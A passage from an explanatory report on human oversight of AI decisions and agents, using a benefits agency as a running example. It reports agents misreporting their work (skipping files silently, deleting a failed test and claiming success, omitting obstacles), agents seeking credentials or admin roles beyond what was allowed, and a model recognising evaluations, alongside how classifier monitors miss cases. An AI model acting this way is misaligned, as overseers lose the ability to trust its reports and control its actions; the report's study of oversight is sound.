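Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of confidence scores as inconsistent. The best recent evidence for using the scores is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted in June 2026. It followed their earlier trial of flawed advice.

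Seventy-two physicians with AI training each assessed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each one. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registration, the physicians worked in a supervised session of about 75 minutes and saw prepared recommendations, so their prompting skill couldn't affect the result.

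Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. The second was a rating and a traffic light for each case, based on three AI models' average confidence in the recommendation. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100 percent, and green meant all three models were completely confident.

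Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points (p = 0.016).

The benefit could therefore be anywhere from slight to large. The trial gave both cues together, so it can't separate their effects. The score also combines cases with and without errors, so a physician could gain points by catching a planted error or by accepting good advice more confidently. Besides encouraging caution, the traffic light gave the physicians a second opinion from three models about which recommendations to doubt, so the result probably depends on how good that opinion was.

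This remedy takes a reviewer only seconds per case, although the organisation has to run the extra models. The main danger is that the screen will show green for a wrong answer. The agency's alarm misses ten of the 50 daily errors, and if every unflagged claim were shown in green, caseworkers would have even less reason to look for those ten.

#### Training and feedback

Twenty hours of training didn't protect the physicians in the earlier trial, and Sterz and colleagues call the benefits of training inconsistent. Giving the same course to the agency's 13 caseworkers would take 260 hours in total (about 35 working days). It is more likely to be worth the time if the agency has already used planted cases to find out what the caseworkers don't know, such as how the rules treat self-employed income.

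Feedback on planted cases can also change the criterion. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which 290 people sorted images of white blood cells on an app. Of the images that needed sorting, 20 percent showed cancerous cells. A third of all the images people saw were planted, with known answers, and people learned immediately whether they had got those right.

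When 20 percent of the planted images were cancerous, the same share as among the cells people were sorting, they missed around 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells. When the researchers increased the share in the planted images to 50 percent, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms, apparently because they had learned to expect more cancer than there was.

This takes only the time spent on planted cases. It could help a reviewer who has stopped expecting errors, especially where missing an error does much more harm than wrongly overriding the system. But it would backfire for the agency's tested reviewer if she checked claims at random, because she already overrides the system too readily, given that it is right 95 percent of the time.

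#### Less work at a time

CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners at airport checkpoints began to miss more planted threats after ten minutes when their workload was high. Their detection rate fell by 2 percent at first and then faster. The EU limits continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, though *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over time.

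Reviewing in short stints loses the agency little working time if caseworkers can answer letters in between. Giving them an extra minute per claim adds almost 17 hours of work a day if they review 1,000 claims daily. The agency can give them the same extra time per claim without adding hours by having them review fewer claims.

#### A second reviewer

Whether a second reviewer helps depends on how the reviewers' verdicts are combined. Suppose two or three people each check all 1,000 claims, with the same rates as the tested reviewer, and their mistakes are unrelated.

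| Who can change a decision | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors left that day | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 60% | 5% | 67 | 100 hours |
| Either of two | 84% | 10% | 101 | 192 hours |
| Two who both agree | 36% | 0.25% | 34 | 108 hours |
| Two out of three | 65% | 0.7% | 25 | 211 hours |

Letting either reviewer override the AI alone nearly doubles the reviewing time and makes the results worse than no review, because each reviewer overrides some correct decisions. Requiring both to agree adds only about eight hours, since the second reviewer checks only the 77 or so claims that the first wants to change.

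These figures are optimistic because real reviewers share blind spots. Skitka's pairs of students, for example, did no better than people who worked alone. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, only 10 percent of images showed cancerous cells, and individuals missed 51 percent of these. A majority vote of seven people missed even more. If each person is more likely to miss an error than to catch it, the majority will usually miss it too. If three independent reviewers each catch 40 percent of errors, a majority vote catches only 35 percent.

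### Why override rates are poor evidence

An agency can count overrides without planting test cases, but the total doesn't prove that oversight works because it doesn't separate good changes from bad ones.

The parole experiment shows the same problem with real people. When participants had no chart, they were no more accurate with the AI than without it, even though they went against it in 41 percent of their decisions, a rate that could be mistaken for vigilance. Because the AI was right exactly half the time, their accuracy implies that they rejected about 51 percent of its wrong recommendations but also about 32 percent of its right ones.

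Overrides become useful once somebody checks whether they were correct. If the agency's reviewer changes 77 decisions a day, a colleague can recheck all of them in about eight hours and find the roughly 47 that were correct before she changed them. That one day of rechecking gives a better estimate of her false override rate than the 200 correct decisions planted over a month did.

Rechecking takes much longer than planting errors as a way to measure her catch rate. The 20 errors she missed are among more than 900 decisions she confirmed, so a colleague who rechecked those at random would spend, on average, over four and a half hours for each missed error found. A planted error takes six minutes of the reviewer's time. The agency should therefore plant mostly wrong decisions and recheck real overrides. The draft European standard has a clause on testing for automation bias. Adding a requirement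 to report both rates, along with the number and kind of errors planted, would make it much harder to present a reviewer as effective just because she is busy.

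## Can people oversee AI agents that work faster than they can read?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. Its overseer has to follow a long series of actions, while a reviewer in a planted-case test judges one finished decision at a time. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its system with an agent that handles each claim from start to finish. The agent reads the documents, emails employers about missing payslips, updates the claimant's record, issues the payment and sends the letter. If each claim takes 20 actions and the agency handles 1,000 claims a day, the agent takes 20,000 actions a day.

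### What changes when a system acts

Small error rates add up over a long task. If the agent gets each action right 99 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake, about 18 percent of claims will contain at least one error. To cut that share to 5 percent, it would have to get more than 99.7 percent of its actions right.

This calculation treats the errors as unrelated, but an early mistake often causes later ones. If the agent reads a yearly income as a monthly one in its third step, the record, the refusal and the letter will all agree with the wrong figure, and the file will look orderly. An agent that noticed its own mistakes would do better, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

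Some actions can't be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million individual tool uses by agents running on the company's Claude models. Only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. But nearly half of the tool uses were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version of a file. The share would be higher at the benefits agency, where decision letters alone would make up 5 percent of all actions.

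The reviewer also often sees only the agent's own summary of its work. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents, and compared their reports with records of which files they had opened. In two-thirds of runs the agent skipped some of the files, and in about four out of five of those it didn't tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs where they skipped files without saying so as in runs where they opened every file.

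Severe cases seem much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found serious misrepresentation of success in about 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then listed the conversion as complete. The two figures differ partly because Zhang counted only severe cases, and probably also because few everyday tasks require an agent to read every file in a large collection.

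Newer models don't necessarily write more complete reports. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests the company's new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), summarizing OpenAI's safety documentation in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, wrote that the models did about as well as their predecessor on most other alignment tests.

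At the agency, an omission like this could mean that the summary reads "income checked" when an employer never answered the agent's email. To guard against this, the agency can have ordinary software list the documents the agent opened and the requests that failed, so that the caseworker can check the summary against the list.

### Five arrangements

Many organisations combine the following arrangements. The hours assume that approving an action takes ten seconds and checking it properly takes six minutes.

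| Arrangement | Cost at the benefits agency | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 56 hours a day | People approve without reading |
| A person approves only risky actions | 35 hours a day for 300 refusals and 50 changes of bank details | The harm comes from an action that nobody listed as risky |
| Limits on what the agent can reach | Set-up, upkeep, and tasks that the agent can no longer do | The agent does harm within its limits, or exceptions widen them |
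| A person reviews finished work | 100 hours a day for every claim, 5 for a sample of 50 | The reviewer relies on the agent's summary, or finds the error too late |
| Another AI system screens actions, and people handle the exceptions | Computing, and staff time for exceptions | The screening system misjudges what people have permitted |

### Approving every action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command.

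The company hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it was about to replace most approval requests with an automated check. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the artificial environment, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. The article doesn't give their false alarm rate. But the true catch rate could be several times higher and still be too low for a main safeguard. If 20 of the agency's 20,000 daily actions were dangerous, caseworkers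 who did as well as the testers would stop about three.

People seem more willing to object when the question is worth their attention. Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of these plans. A rejection may just mean that the user prefers another design, so the rate isn't evidence that users catch more dangers. But a plan is short enough to read and describes a choice that a person can judge. If the agency's agent proposed to email 40 employers and refuse every claim without a reply in two days, a caseworker could immediately see that two days is too short.

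#### What users do as they gain experience

Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 percent for new users.

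Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more help, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from other users to begin with. An interruption also doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught an error. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17 percent).

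Watching agents also gets harder as they work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In vigilance experiments, people watching for rare signals do worse after half an hour.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. These pauses help when the agent is uncertain, but not when it misreads an income figure and treats it as correct.

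Other users neither approve an agent's actions nor watch it work. By the summer of 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point switched off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. If an organisation requires approval for every action, its staff may quietly switch off all the requests.

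### Approving only the risky actions

When agents ask for approval less often, people have more time for each request, but someone has to choose correctly which actions need approval. Users who write their own exemptions tend to make them too broad. Many Claude Code users had a rule that let the agent run any Python program without asking, which is nearly the same as letting it run any command.

Even a careful list of actions that need approval can miss harm that develops over several steps. Suppose the agency requires approval for refusals and changes of bank details, but not for changes of address. The agent wrongly changes a claimant's address and then writes to her for a missing document, but she never gets the letter. Two weeks later the agent proposes a refusal for lack of evidence. The caseworker finds a request, a deadline and no reply in the file, and approves the refusal because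 it is correct based on that record. To catch the error, the caseworker would have to check the earlier address change, which nobody had considered risky.

The agency could have the software show every change to the claimant's record next to the proposed refusal, which adds a few seconds per check.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Limits on what an agent can do work even when nobody is paying attention. The agency could let the agent open only the claim it is working on, draft letters but not send them, and issue payments only up to a fixed amount. These limits also matter because a system may not always obey an instruction to stop.

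Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish access control, which governs the data an agent can see, from action control, which governs the conclusions it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. An agency that has only managed access could give the agent the same login as a caseworker. The agent could then do everything a caseworker can, thousands of times a day.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent from the rest of a computer as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. This creates pressure to widen the limits. Agents also sometimes try to exceed them without hostile intent. In one case, an agent got an error when logging in to a service and began searching the computer for other people's or programs' credentials that might work. In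 another, someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Automated checks of the kind Anthropic now uses would block the first action and did block the second.

Limits don't help with mistakes inside them. An agent that may refuse claims can refuse the wrong ones without exceeding its permissions.

### Reviewing finished work

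Programmers have long reviewed each other's code before it goes into use. One submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it, comments on it and approves it. Coding agents have made these changes much faster to write.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer, which the company reached after ten months. By then, its total volume of changes had grown to 3.1 times the early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times.

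| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

People didn't review less in total. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. But the percentages and the growth in volume together imply that the number of changes with no human review rose roughly ninefold. At the start, 11 of every 100 changes had no human review. By the end, there were 310 changes for each of those 100, and about 99 of the 310 had none.

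He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. The missing reviews may not have been catching much, or the defects may take longer to appear. Neither measure would detect security holes or code that is becoming harder to maintain. The data also come from one company with unlimited AI budgets, which is a poor guide to the average employer.

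The main problem at the same company was the total volume of changes, and there is some evidence that people did not approve AI-written changes with less scrutiny. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to completion.

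Public projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, though the gap disappeared when contributors, rather than changes, were weighted equally. Among "fleet operators", contributors with signs of especially heavy automation, the review rate was below 30 percent. Their rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so automation can't explain all of the difference.

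Many developers now also use AI to help them review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of the developers surveyed used it to understand a change or guide their review, and 25 percent used it to decide which parts needed attention. The results don't show that this removes the difficulty of reviewing so much code, and it adds work, because 89 percent check whether AI-posted comments are valid. A reviewer who understands a change only through an AI summary has the same problem as the caseworker who reads "income checked".

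He and colleagues recommend that organisations plan review capacity as carefully as output, and decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. The agency could base its agent's daily limit on how many claims its caseworkers can properly check.

### Screening by other AI systems

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, a separate AI system, called a classifier, checks each potentially harmful action before the agent takes it. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

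The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. It works in two stages, a quick filter followed by a slower check. In an early evaluation, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions. Adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4 percent, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 percent.

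The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, so the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a manager at the benefits agency might write "tidy up the old claims", and the classifier might treat this as permission to close 40 claims that are still waiting for medical reports.

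In the experiment with the planted commands, auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, while the human testers blocked 143. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to just 89.6 percent. Neither caught the remaining 110. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's misses instead of six. At least in this setting, people were worse at catching the commands the classifier missed than the ones it blocked.

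Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

Screening can cover far more than staff could read. OpenAI, for instance, monitors the complete record of its most capable models' work inside the company, including their written reasoning. The agency would still need people to review the actions the classifier blocks. At the 0.4 percent rate, the classifier would wrongly block about 80 of the agent's 20,000 daily actions, and checking them all would take a caseworker eight hours. The agency would also need to sample the actions the classifier allows, as it does with the claims its alarm doesn't flag.

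### What official texts ask for

Guidance specific to AI agents is recent. Singapore issued a framework in 2026, and NIST is working on agent standards. Older texts on AI also apply to agents, but they mostly concern single decisions and outputs.

UNESCO's call for "final human determination" where an impact is hard to reverse applies well to fast agents. A person would have to approve the refusal letter before it is sent, but the agent could still look up payslips on its own. The ability to override or decommission a harmful system, which the OECD calls for, would presumably include cancelling the agent's logins, since actions it has already scheduled might otherwise go ahead. The documented oversight processes that NIST lists as an outcome could cover which actions need approval and who receives the exceptions.

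The EU AI Act is harder to apply because Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to reverse an output, and nobody can reverse an email that an employer has already read. So a provider would have to delay such actions long enough for someone to stop them, or explain why that would be disproportionate. But the Act doesn't require a person to approve every action.

Anthropic argues in its February study that rules should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It thinks rules should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The company would benefit from such rules, but the evidence on approval requests supports its argument. However, an inspector can count approvals much more easily than she can judge whether someone was in a position to intervene. She could ask the organisation to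 plant dangerous actions and report how many it stopped, and how quickly.

### Can human review remain the main safeguard?

Supporters of human review can point out that a tester clicking through requests is not reviewing them carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and says its classifier doesn't replace careful review of those changes. Checking work can also be much easier than doing it. For example, a programmer can test code that she couldn't have written. The test has to be kept where the agent can't change it, since Zhang's example shows that an agent may delete a test it can't pass.

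Better testing before release can't simply replace review, because people still need some way to find out what a system does in real use. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, often recognised when it was being evaluated. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

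One argument against relying on human review is that AI systems can produce more than people can check, as already happened at He and colleagues' company. A more basic problem arises when the system knows more than the person checking it. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it and see whether it works, while checking an answer in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. If checking an answer takes the same expertise as producing it, a reviewer with less expertise than the system won't recognise its mistakes, however much time she has.

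The break-even condition for review also becomes very strict when an agent is highly accurate. If the agent gets one decision in 1,000 wrong and a reviewer catches half of those errors, review improves the results only if she wrongly changes fewer than one in 2,000 of the agent's right decisions. Few people could work that precisely.

This argument applies to correcting individual outputs. It is much weaker against people deciding an agent's purpose, what it may access and which steps need their approval, because they don't have to outperform the agent at its task to make those decisions. But those decisions do require somebody to understand what the agent is doing, and that understanding can fade as people read less of its work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes auditing people's understanding for this reason. The agency could try something similar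 by asking a caseworker each month to explain ten of the agent's decisions from the documents alone. If she can't, the agency should reduce what the agent may do without her.
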